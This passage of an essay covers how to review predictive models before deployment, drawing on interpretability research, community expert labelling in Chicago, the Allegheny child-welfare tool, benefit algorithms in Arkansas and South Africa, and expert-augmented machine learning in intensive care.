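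People usually reply that some tasks need models nobody can read. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) says that black boxes perform better on unstructured material and on data with very many features, and that governments use them widely for this reason. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) says that building an equally accurate interpretable model takes considerable subject expertise, and asks whether an accurate black box might sometimes be enough. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more work, but thinks the work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

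The disagreement is now narrower than it first appears. Rudin's 2025 paper limits the claim that interpretable models are as accurate as complex ones mainly to noisy problems, such as readmission and loan default, where two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Recognizing a chair in a picture is not noisy in this sense, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin agrees that complex neural networks dominate in vision and language. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, also allow exceptions where a model is never wrong, where nobody needs a reason, or where no interpretable model is practical.

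Even on tabular data, black boxes may perform slightly better than generalized additive models (GAMs). On 13 real datasets in Selbæk and Hammer's *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM without pairwise terms. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the gap to interactions between features, so pairwise terms might close part of it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) still describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. Researchers are also trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a large pre-trained network produces the curves of a GAM.

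A lead of 0.017 on a held-out test may not be worth having. Reasoning errors can raise a model's score on that test, so part of the lead may come from rules that a reviewer would reject. Rudin suggests that anyone introducing a black box should at least have to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. Reviewers could ask for that figure, and then for evidence that the difference matters in the decision.

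### How a post hoc explanation can hide a rule

If an organisation keeps its black-box model, reviewers may get a post hoc explanation, which is produced after training and describes what the model seems to rely on. One method is to train a simple model to imitate the black box. RuleMatrix does this with a rule list, and Ming and colleagues measure the list's fidelity, the share of cases in which it matches the black box's answer.

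A rule list with high fidelity to a black-box model can still hide an error in the model's reasoning. Suppose 3% of patients have asthma, and the list matches the black box's predictions for every patient except those with asthma. Its fidelity is 97%, but the asthma rule is missing. This is more likely with long lists. When a list has hundreds of rules, RuleMatrix lets users hide those with low support, meaning those that cover few cases, so rules about small groups disappear first.

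An imitation can also contain a rule that the original doesn't. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in such data, so the imitation could use race even if COMPAS used only those two features. Reviewers who relied on the imitation might then demand the removal of race from a model that never used it, and overlook the features that produced racial differences in the scores.

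Other methods, of which SHAP is the best known, assign each feature a share of a single prediction. LIME does this by fitting a simple model around each case. Selbæk and Hammer tested how much of a black-box model's behavior these methods capture by averaging the shares into curves and predicting from the curves alone. SHAP's curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' scores, and LIME's about 54%. These averaged curves can't show interactions between features. If a network lowers the risk score by 1 for older asthmatics and raises it by 1 for an equal number of younger ones, the average curve for asthma is flat, so a reviewer would not see either effect.

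A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She assumes that saving even more would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. With a complex model, either assumption could be wrong, and the explanation gives her no way to check. Günther and colleagues propose that the bank add a card that lists which changes would keep the advice valid and which could invalidate it. They think this could help providers comply with the European Union's AI Act, which gives some affected people a right to a clear explanation.

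Such a card would help the applicant more than someone reviewing the model before deployment. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates contesting one decision from judging whether a model is reliable overall. It argues that ordinary people can't reasonably be expected to judge overall reliability, because that takes statistical expertise. Measuring error rates does take such expertise, but a patient can notice without it that the hospital's label misses people who fall ill again and go elsewhere.

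Post hoc explanations can still give reviewers a useful lead. One neural network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin, a critic of post hoc explanations, says that even one of these would have exposed the problem. A strange pattern in an explanation is a good reason to investigate, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is sound.

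### Choosing among equally accurate models

Builders normally show reviewers one model, although many others may predict just as well. Rudin and colleagues call the models in a given class that perform about as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder. They illustrate it with data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, on who defaults on a loan. To measure how much a model relies on a feature, they scramble that feature's values and see how much the model's loss, its average penalty for wrong predictions, rises:

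| Model | AUC | External risk estimate scrambled | Recent credit inquiries scrambled | Share of revolving credit in use scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The models' AUCs differ by less than the variation between test samples, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one model over another. But the models reach their predictions in very different ways. An applicant who asked several lenders for quotes might object to the last model because those requests could count against her. A credit analyst might distrust the first because it relies on someone else's estimate.

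Programs can now list every good model of certain simple kinds. One found the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data, and an interactive display lets people browse them. Rudin and colleagues say that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they are shown, because they can see its flaws. Builders usually have to train a new model to address each objection. If they already have the full set of good models, they can search it for one that leaves out sex, for example.

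Reviewers' choice is limited because every model in the set has to fit the same records. In the invented hospital, 7.5% of asthmatics died but 30% would have died at home. If a tenth of all its patients have asthma, a model that ignores asthma has an average penalty only about 0.2% higher than one with the asthma rule, so it would probably be in the set. A model that gives asthmatics the correct risk at home has a penalty about 4% higher and might not be in the set. Reviewers could therefore choose a model without the asthma rule, but might not find one that gives the correct risk.

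### Systems built on language models

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, has no list of rules or set of curves to read. Suppose the hospital replaces its readmission score with a language model that reads discharge notes and picks patients for a phone call. Reviewers can start with the written policy, which instructs the model whom to choose, and any rubric the builders use to grade its answers. If the rubric counts a patient as healthy because she did not return to this hospital, the nurse will recognise the mistake from the old label. But these documents only state what the builders want the model to do, and it may do something else.

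Reviewers can test what a model does by writing their own cases. A nurse could write a note about a patient with heart failure who lives 5 kilometres away, then change only the distance to 90. If the system picks the patient at 5 kilometres but not at 90, she has evidence that it uses distance, without seeing the model's weights. She should run each version many times, because language models can give different answers to the same question, and she should try the change in several notes. The system may give a reason for each answer, but that reason is a post hoc explanation and may not mention distance. The main weakness of this method is that it finds only the problems somebody thinks to test, so former patients should write cases as well as nurses.

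Another option is to make the system work through concepts that people can check. Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, not which pixels mattered. They describe concept bottleneck models, which first turn the input into human-defined concepts and then use those concepts to reach an answer. An expert can inspect and correct the concepts. However, most methods for studying the inside of a model need access to its weights, which the companies behind the most powerful models often keep private.

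A hospital that rents such a model could get some of the same benefit without access to the weights. It could have the model fill in a fixed form from each discharge note, with entries such as "lives alone" or "missed an appointment", and then use a points score based only on the form to decide whom to call. Reviewers could read all the scoring rules and compare the forms with the notes. They would need to check notes from different groups of patients, because the model might record a missed appointment as carelessness for one patient and as a transport problem for another.

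## What people in the data and affected people know that the data omit

Written messages can be harder for an outsider to interpret than laboratory values, because their meaning may depend on people and events that the text doesn't mention. Researchers at Columbia University had this problem when studying gang violence in Chicago. They wanted to train a model to identify tweets expressing aggression or loss, so that social workers and outreach workers could step in before an online quarrel led to a shooting. *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team hired two young men who had left gangs to explain what the tweets meant.

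### The Chicago tweets

The tweets came from 279 users in neighbourhoods with high rates of violence who had all suggested on Twitter that they had some connection with a gang. The two men, one Black and one Latino, lived in similar neighbourhoods and joined the project through a local violence-prevention organisation. They knew the life the tweets described, but they were interpreting other people's tweets and were not necessarily in the data themselves.

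At first, neither man thought of what he knew as expertise, and both left out things they assumed everyone knew. The researchers had them work through tweets alongside people who knew nothing about gangs, which helped the two men see what they needed to explain. The men then wrote notes on 185 tweets, covering the meaning, the emojis and any background events.

The men recognised lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk in a tweet that looks like a comment on a real death. In it, the writer denied killing somebody's friend and claimed not to know him. According to Frey and colleagues, the team would have labelled many tweets that were only song lyrics as aggression without the men's help.

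The team would also have missed some real aggression. A clapping-hands emoji can refer to shooting someone, because "clap" is slang for firing a gun. In another tweet, the author was "Jay Smokin", which looks like a remark about marijuana. The men explained that Jay was a member of a rival gang whom the author had allegedly killed, and that naming the drug after him insulted his gang and boasted about his death. The tweet also mourned a friend whom the Chicago police had shot dead.

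The researchers used these readings to build a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. It was 89.8% accurate on tweets not used in training, compared with 81.5% for a general Twitter tagger from Carnegie Mellon University. The men's help may account for only part of this gap, because the team also designed the new tagger for these tweets.

The men's readings also led to 26 themes, which the team reduced to the labels aggression, loss and other. The researchers then used the readings to train social-work students, who labelled the main set of tweets. Two students read each tweet, and if they disagreed, one of the men or a specialist in the laboratory chose between their interpretations. The students could apply what they had learned to tweets the men had never discussed. For example, they worked out that "no lacking" in one tweet was a warning not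 to be caught without a gun.

A held-out test would not have exposed the mistakes the men corrected, because the test tweets would have had the same wrong labels. However, Frey and colleagues don't compare their classifier with one trained without the men's help, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The men were also shaping labels, which happens before there is a trained model to review.

### How often students and local experts disagreed

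A second study from the project measured how much local knowledge changes the labels. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues gave 1,851 tweets with pictures to two different experts from Chicago and two graduate students in social work. The experts were a man in his early twenties from the community and a woman in her late twenties who did outreach work there. The students had about two weeks of training. The researchers gave the experts no definitions of the labels because they wanted to see how people from the area would apply them.

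| Label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The students and experts mostly agreed about loss and substance use, but the experts saw aggression more than four times as often. The researchers also compared the pair of students with the pair of experts, counting a tweet as aggressive for a pair if either member said so. The pairs disagreed on 19% of the tweets, or roughly 350. In 95% of these, the experts saw aggression and the students didn't.

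Many of the disagreements involved hand gestures. The pairs disagreed about aggression in 42% of the 572 tweets that showed one. The experts could tell "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows support, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows contempt. The students were no more likely to call a tweet aggressive, or to disagree with each other about it, if it showed a gesture. Hiring more students would probably not have revealed that gestures mattered.

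The students were sometimes quicker than the experts to see trouble. When a picture showed a joint and the pairs disagreed about substance use, the students were nearly always the ones who had applied the label.

In interviews, the experts explained some of their choices. The woman recognised a handmade card as the kind that people make in prison and send home, so she counted the picture as loss. Both experts recognised the faces in a drawing as well-known local rappers who had all been killed. They also thought a house with a line of people outside was a place to buy drugs.

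But the gap may have causes besides different knowledge. The experts finished the whole set in about two days and admitted sometimes choosing the wrong label by accident. Patton and colleagues also suggest that the experts may have been readier to see aggression because a missed threat could lead to the death of someone they knew. The students may have been reluctant to reinforce stereotypes about young people of colour. The study did not compare the labels with later violence, so it can't show who was better at recognising real danger.

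### Families scored by the Allegheny tool

Families who have dealt with child protection also object that official records contain far more about some parents than about others. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored reports of suspected child abuse and neglect in the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, since 2016. When someone phones the county's hotline, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The tool searches county records on the family and produces a score from 1 to 20. These records have included earlier child-protection cases, time in jail, and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. A higher score means a higher predicted chance that the county will remove a child from home within two years. Screeners can overrule the score.

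Eubanks (2018), who interviewed parents in the county for her book *Automating Inequality*, argues that the tool treats parenting while poor as poor parenting. Suppose two mothers get the same treatment for the same depression, one at a county clinic and the other from a therapist covered by her employer's insurance. The county can use only the first mother's treatment record. A parent who has relied on public clinics could explain this to the builders, who might otherwise assume that a feature called "mental-health treatment" measures how ill someone is.

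The label has a similar weakness. Removing a child is the county's own decision, so the model may partly learn which families the county tends to separate. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed staff who used the tool at work. Staff also pointed out that the score took no account of what the caller had alleged, and that it predicted removal over two years, while they had to judge whether a child was safe now.

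*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) describes workshops on predictive tools in child protection with 83 people, including families, agency staff and service providers. Two members of the research team had led the development of the Allegheny tool. Distrust of the existing system was an important reason why participants were uncomfortable with algorithms in it. A more accurate model may do little to change this, because a parent who believes that caseworkers treated her unfairly will also distrust a score based on what they wrote about her.

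In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They held seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants feared that the tools would continue or worsen existing problems. They suggested using data to support families instead, and some of their proposals needed little or no technology. Both studies collected concerns but did not test them against case records.

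Some evidence supports the tool. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, a group that includes its developers, reported in 2020 that children with high scores were more likely to go to hospital with injuries. The county doesn't decide who gets injured, so the score seems to reflect some real danger as well as the county's own practices. But a model can identify many children at risk and still score one family higher than another only because the county has more records on it, so this finding doesn't answer the objection about private treatment.

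In late 2018, the county introduced a second version of the tool that no longer predicted whether someone would report the family again. Eubanks had objected to this prediction because people sometimes make false reports out of spite. The new version still predicted whether the child would be removed from home. Criticism may have contributed to the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Errors that claimants found after deployment

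It is hard to say what the correct Allegheny score for a family would have been. Mistakes are easier to identify in two benefit systems, in Arkansas and South Africa, that used rules written by officials and software designers instead of a trained model. In both, affected people discovered that something was wrong only after the system was in use. These cases show what claimants know, but they do not show that a review before deployment would have revealed this knowledge or that anyone would have acted on it.

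Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as washing and getting out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. The state cut help for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved (Lecher, 2018, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care*).

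Dobbs knew that 32 hours were too few, but she couldn't see what had gone wrong in the calculation. The faults emerged when Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. A software company had used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems caused by diabetes. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people and mostly gave them too few hours. In another case, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the foot was missing. The claimant could have corrected that answer immediately, but finding the coding errors required lawyers and access to the software.

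In South Africa, the disputed system checks who qualifies for the Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant began in May 2020 and now pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults whose income is no more than R624 a month. The social security agency compares each application with government databases and asks banks how much money the applicant received that month.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, a challenge to these rules, Judge Twala (2025) recorded the claimants' main objection to the bank check, which was that it shows how much money arrived but not why. The legal scholar Gaffley explains that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

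Suppose a woman earns R350 one month by washing clothes, and her brother sends her R400 for their mother's medicine. Her bank reports R750, which is over the limit, although she has only R350 to live on. If she sends the R400 on to a sister who lives near a pharmacy, it counts as the sister's income too. Deposits are a poor proxy for income, much as cost was for illness in the American health-care tool. The woman knows what the R400 was for, but the bank's total doesn't show it.

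The rules also made the mistake hard for her to correct. An appeal could not include evidence that was missing from the original application, so she couldn't add a letter from her brother. The government conceded in court that this rule was too narrow.

The databases contained errors too. The claimants cited a 2021 report by a South African research unit, which noted that the unemployment data were one to two years old and estimated that the system wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, about 4.5 million out of 13 million. On appeal, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), the claimants put the database error rate at 33% and the rejection rate for applicants' appeals at 99%. The government disputes the claimants' case.

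Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when stricter rules took effect in April 2022. Gaffley attributes the decline to the digital application process, but the judgment shows that the new rules also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline the bank check caused. The limit rose to R624 after another court challenge.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, brought the case with the campaign group #PayTheGrants and supported it with sworn statements from 79 applicants. The National Treasury replied that no other check could prove income as reliably. It also said leaving loans and gifts out of the calculation could cost up to R60 billion a year.

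In January 2025, the High Court held that the bank and database checks were unlawful and that one-off payments and gifts do not count as income (Daily Maverick, *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people*, 2026). Judge Twala accepted that public money needs safeguards, but he found that the online-only application had an ulterior purpose of limiting how many people received the grant. If he is right, officials might have ignored claimants' objections even if they had heard them before launch, because excluding people helped the agency stay within its budget.

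The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa* (Damons, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the government acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. He also argued that replacing the automated process with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis" because about 15 million people are in the system. The court had not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

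### Whether a person's position gives them knowledge

A general argument for consulting people like these comes from feminist philosophy of science. Haraway (1988) argues in *Situated Knowledges* that everyone knows the world from a particular position. This matters for model review because organisations record what they need for their own work. A bank needs to know that R400 arrived, but not that it was for medicine. The account holder knows what it was for, and she has a strong reason to notice the mistake because she could lose the grant. If everyone on a review team works for the organisation, they are likely to overlook what its records leave out.

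Patton and colleagues rely on symbolic interactionism, a related sociological theory that people learn what things mean through their dealings with others. On this view, someone who has lived among Chicago gangs will understand their gestures in a way that is hard to learn from a manual.

This argument gives a reason to expect affected people to know some things the builders don't. It doesn't follow that affected people are right about the model as a whole, and Haraway warns against treating the views of oppressed people as beyond criticism.

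People in similar positions disagree. Patton and colleagues' two Chicago experts agreed on only about 43% of the tweets that at least one of them called aggressive. The two men in the earlier study also gave conflicting interpretations. Frey and colleagues attribute this to the men's different experiences, acknowledge that two people may not represent a whole community, and suggest using focus groups. Conflicts between gangs also change quickly, so someone who left a year ago may not know about the latest ones.

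Patton and colleagues trained a simple model to predict from the contents of a picture whether the students and experts would disagree. After only 50 tweets, it did much better than a baseline that used only how often they disagreed. A team could use this method to send the cases most likely to cause disagreement to several local experts instead of one.

Personal experience is also a poor guide to how common an error is. The 79 sworn statements can show that the South African system wrongly rejects people, but not whether it wrongly rejects 1% or 35% of eligible applicants. The claimants' side chose whose statements to submit, and people with no complaint had little reason to provide a statement.

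Even a caseworker who sees many claims can easily miss a pattern. Suppose an agency wrongly rejects 12% of rural claimants and 8% of urban ones, and she handles 50 claims from each group. On average, she will see six wrongful rejections among the rural claims and four among the urban ones. But about three times in ten, she will by chance see at least as many among the urban claims as among the rural ones, even if she recognises every mistake. Records of 50,000 claims from each group would show the difference clearly if they marked which rejections were wrong, but the agency would probably have to ask claimants to find that out.

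Experts and affected people can disagree about facts or about what a system should do. If a claimant says that a deposit was a loan and an official thinks it was wages, a letter from the lender could settle the matter, but it couldn't settle whether a loan should count as income. The Treasury and the claimants disagreed about that because they had different views of what the grant was for and how much the country could afford.

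The Chicago labels involve both kinds of disagreement. An outreach worker is more likely than a student to know what a hand gesture means. But how threatening a tweet should be before the model flags it depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm may do little harm if it leads to a visit from an outreach worker, but it could lead to an arrest if the police use the model. Frey and colleagues chose to share their data and methods with community organisations and not with the police, partly because they feared that police use would lead to more arrests of people of colour.

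## How a review is run before deployment

Claimants in Arkansas and South Africa noticed faults because the systems had already cut their care or refused them money. A review before deployment has to draw out the same kind of knowledge before the system harms anyone. It can follow eight steps:

1. State the decision that the model will serve.
2. Choose the reviewers.
3. Teach them what they need to read the rules.
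4. Record what they expect before they see the model.
5. Show them the rules.
6. Collect their disagreements.
7. Investigate each one.
8. Record the response and who decided on it.

This list combines steps from several studies, none of which included them all. An invented example shows how the steps fit together. A city has 400 social homes to let each year and 3,000 households on its waiting list. Its staff have used old applications to train a six-rule points score that predicts which households will enter an emergency shelter within twelve months.

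### Preparing the reviewers

The city first writes down how it will use the score: each month, the housing office will offer vacant homes to the households with the most points, and everyone else will keep waiting. Without this statement, one reviewer might think the city will use the score only to decide whom to phone, while another thinks it will use the score to decide who gets a home. They could then disagree about a rule because they have different uses in mind, as the hospital and the insurer would about asthma.

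Next, the city invites four caseworkers, four applicants on the waiting list and four people whose applications the office closed. It has no current address for the last four, so it has to find them through shelters and charities. If it invited only people who answer its letters, it would miss the most useful objection in this example.

The applicants and caseworkers should meet separately at first. In *Deliberating with AI*, Zhang, Walker and colleagues (2023) ran workshops on admissions to a master's programme and kept students apart from faculty, partly because a student might later take a course taught by one of the faculty participants. An applicant has even more reason to keep quiet in front of a caseworker who handles her file.

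Reviewers need to know what a rule is, what the label counts and what the average risk is, but not how training works. Participants in the admissions workshops could interpret a model's weights and discuss individual applicants, but they struggled with a screen that showed two mathematical definitions of fairness. The facilitators moved the discussion to diversity and social class, which people found easier to talk about. The city can check understanding by asking each reviewer to explain a practice rule in their own words. Without this check, it won't know whether a reviewer disagrees with a rule or has misread it.

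### Asking for expectations first

The city now describes the six groups of households that the rules pick out, without showing any points or risks. Each reviewer marks on a five-point scale whether a group is more or less likely than the average applicant to enter a shelter. The city averages the answers and ranks the groups from 1 (lowest risk) to 6 (highest). It also ranks them by the risk in its records, and only then shows the reviewers the results. The gap is the rank in the records minus the reviewers' rank:

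| Group (invented numbers) | Points | Recorded risk | Rank in records | Reviewers' rank | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more shelter stays in three years | +3 | 35% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Eviction notice in the past year | +3 | 30% | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Left hospital or prison in the past six months | +2 | 24% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Child under five | +1 | 15% | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Staying with friends or relatives | −1 | 8% | 2 | 1 | +1 |
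| Missed two or more appointments | −2 | 3% | 1 | 5 | −4 |

Experts write down what they expect before they see the patterns because people can find a reason for almost any pattern once they have seen it. A caseworker who hears that households with missed appointments rarely enter a shelter might suppose that those households found somewhere else to live, which sounds sensible enough that nobody would check. If she has already written that these households are at high risk, she has to explain why the pattern differs from her prediction.

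Small gaps mean little because each rank depends on the others. The two gaps of +1 disappear if the city leaves out the missed-appointments group and ranks the other five.

The reviewers then write down their objections individually, with reasons, before they discuss them. Otherwise, the first confident speaker can decide what everybody else talks about. The tool in the admissions workshops similarly put each participant's choices, reasons and doubts on a shared board before the group talked.

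Zhang and colleagues were short of time, so they settled by majority vote any disagreements over which features to use, and the facilitator broke ties. The city shouldn't vote on which objections to investigate, because only one of its twelve reviewers may know about a fault. It should also ask them for objections to rules with no gap, and for anything important that the rules leave out.

### Three objections

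One of the people with a closed application objects to the rule about missed appointments. She missed hers because the letters went to a friend's flat that she had already left, and the office then closed her file. A caseworker adds that staff stop checking the shelters' registers once they close a file, so the office's records show no later shelter stay for these households, even if they had one.

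The city picks 200 closed files at random and looks for the applicants in the shelters' registers, because all its own closed files have the same gap. It finds that 44 of the applicants entered a shelter within a year, which is 22%, not 3%, and upholds the objection. The reviewers were right that the risk was high, although they had ranked the group fifth and 22% would put it third from the bottom.

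Two caseworkers object to the points given for an eviction notice. They think a notice is weak evidence that a household will need shelter, because most tenants pay what they owe and stay. The city checks the shelters' registers for 400 households that received a notice. Of these, 120 (30%) entered a shelter, compared with 12% of all applicants. Most households with a notice did not enter a shelter, which fits what the caseworkers said, but their risk was still much higher than that of applicants overall.

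The city also finds out why the caseworkers had this impression. They mostly meet tenants who have asked for help with unpaid rent, and only 9 of the 100 such tenants in the sample entered a shelter. The city rejects the objection as the caseworkers stated it, but they would have been correct to object more narrowly that the rule overstates the risk for tenants who get this help.

The third objection is to the points for earlier shelter stays. A woman who has waited seven years accepts that these households face a 35% risk, but she thinks homes should go to whoever has waited longest. A man who has stayed in shelters four times thinks they should go to the people in most danger. The gap for this rule was zero, so comparing ranks did not reveal the dispute.

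Records can show how each choice would affect the number of households entering a shelter. Suppose the longest-waiting households have an 8% risk of entering a shelter that year, and a home keeps any household out of one. If the city gave 50 homes to them instead of to households with repeated shelter stays, about 14 more households would enter a shelter that year. The woman could accept that figure and still think seven years of waiting should count for more, so no record can settle this disagreement.

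The city can tell a factual objection from a dispute over values by asking what finding would make the reviewer withdraw the objection. The caseworkers who objected about the closed files could name such a finding, but the woman could not. If the city treated her objection as factual, it would tell her that the rule predicts well, which she never denied. It might also put the caseworkers' objection to a vote, as if it were a matter of opinion, and keep a rule that is wrong.

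Some objections need splitting into a factual part and a value part. In the admissions workshops, nearly all the students preferred a model that accepted too many applicants to one that rejected too many. One student thought that admitting an unqualified applicant would harm nobody else, but a professor thought it was worse to admit someone who could not succeed. Whether weaker applicants fail and whether they take places from others are factual questions, while how much it is worth to give someone a chance is a question of values. The university could not have fully answered the factual questions from its own data, because it did not track the applicants it rejected.

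For each objection, the city records what the reviewer said, what evidence the staff checked, what they changed and who made the decision. The entry for shelter stays should name the councillors who chose between risk and waiting time, so that nobody can later present their choice as a result of the data. Without these entries, staff could drop an awkward objection and the reviewers would have no way to find out.

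### Expert-augmented machine learning

The city can discuss six rules in an afternoon, but many models have hundreds. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) turns the comparison of ranks into an algorithm that also retrains the model. The study used records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2008, each with 17 features and a label for whether the patient died in hospital.

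A program called RuleFit grew many small decision trees and turned the paths through them into about 2,000 if-then rules. It then fitted a weight to each rule under a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, leaving 126 rules. Each rule describes a group of patients, such as those over 75 with low blood pressure and poor responsiveness.

Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco saw the typical values for the group of patients matching each rule, next to those of all patients. They judged on a five-point scale whether belonging to the group raised or lowered the risk of death, without seeing how many of the group had died. They took 41 minutes on average and received $100 each. Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules by the clinicians' average answer and by the recorded death rate, then inspected the 12 rules whose two ranks differed most, six in each direction.

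One of these gaps exposed a coding problem. The clinicians rated a group with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is, as much more likely to die than the records suggested. The database gave the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube, because staff could not assess their responsiveness. The researchers confirmed this with the team that runs the database. In a later version of the data, 28% of patients with a low score and no tube died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube.

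Two other gaps involved a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Higher values are healthier, so the clinicians expected few deaths among patients who had them. But 54% of patients had no measurement, and the researchers had filled in the average. Nearly all of these patients had no breathing tube, while 60% of the patients with a measurement had one, so the model had learned to use the measure as a sign of who had a tube. Among patients with high values, 4.6% of those without a tube died, compared with 13% of those with one. Caruana and a colleague, Sarah Tan, had already told the researchers about the problem with missing values, so the gaps alone did not reveal all this.

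Gennatas and colleagues attribute six of the 12 gaps to mistakes by the clinicians, who overrated the danger of being over 80 without other serious problems and underrated the danger indicated by two abnormal blood tests. The same coding problem may have affected the remaining three rules, which combined low coma scores with a slow pulse. A large gap therefore shows which rules to investigate, but not whether the records or the experts are wrong.

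### How the gaps change the model

The algorithm then refits the weights to minimise this total:

Σ L(yᵢ, c₀ + Σ cₖrᵢₖ) + λ Σ (|Δₖ| / sₖ) × |cₖ|

The first part is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. Here yᵢ is patient i's outcome, rᵢₖ is 1 if the patient fits rule k and 0 otherwise, cₖ is the rule's weight, and c₀ is a starting value. The second part penalizes giving weight to a rule with a large gap Δₖ. This penalty is smaller when the clinicians disagreed more among themselves, as measured by the spread of their answers, sₖ. If λ is zero, their answers have no effect, and if it is very large, only rules with no gap keep any weight. A simpler version deletes every rule whose gap is above some limit.

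Deleting rules made predictions worse on held-out patients from the same data. Gennatas and colleagues then tested the models on the same patients after the database team had recoded some values, and on new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. On both sets, deleting the rules with the largest gaps improved predictions, but deleting too many made them worse again, for example when only the 53 rules with the smallest gaps were left.

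The method also helped when data were scarce. When tested on the recoded records, models restricted to rules with small gaps stopped improving after about 400 training patients, while models with all the rules needed about 800. The restricted models were still better with 6,400 training patients. The advantage disappeared when the training and test patients came from the same version of the database.

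Builders who choose λ with an ordinary held-out test will therefore tend to set it to zero, which ignores the experts. They need to choose it using a separate set of cases from another place or period, and preferably keep a third set for the final test.

The penalty doesn't repair a fault, and it also shrinks correct rules, such as those based on the two blood tests. Averaging the answers can hide rare knowledge. If one nurse out of fifteen knows how staff code the coma scale, her answer will hardly change the average. The city's reviewers could explain why they disagreed, while the clinicians only chose a number from 1 to 5.

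### Later trials in intensive care

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators. The model predicts whether a child will be successfully off the ventilator twelve hours later. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists judged 46 rules, taking about 20 minutes each.

In the results, one rule had a gap of 15 places and a spread of 0.41, so its penalty factor was about 37. Another had a larger gap of 22 places, but its factor was only about 21 because the experts disagreed more, with a spread of 1.06.

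Deleting the three rules with the largest factors lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814 on held-out children from the same hospital and raised it from 0.791 to 0.799 at a second hospital. Digitale and colleagues say a difference this small is unlikely to matter to patients. They had no separate data for deciding how many rules to delete, so they reported seven versions of the model, three of which were clearly better than the original at the second hospital.

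The rule with the largest factor described children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The experts thought these children had a good chance of coming off it soon, but none in the training data had done so. The researchers suspect that the experts misread the 12 hours as the point at which doctors judged a child ready to come off. The training data were also misleading, since 20% of such children in the held-out data and 40% at the second hospital did come off successfully. Testing the questions with a few clinicians first might have revealed the misreading.

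The review found no major fault in the data, but it could not test the label. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly predicts when clinicians choose to remove the tube, not whether a child could have managed without it earlier. Clinicians who rank groups of patients can agree completely with such a label, so someone has to compare it with the decision the model is meant to support to find the problem.

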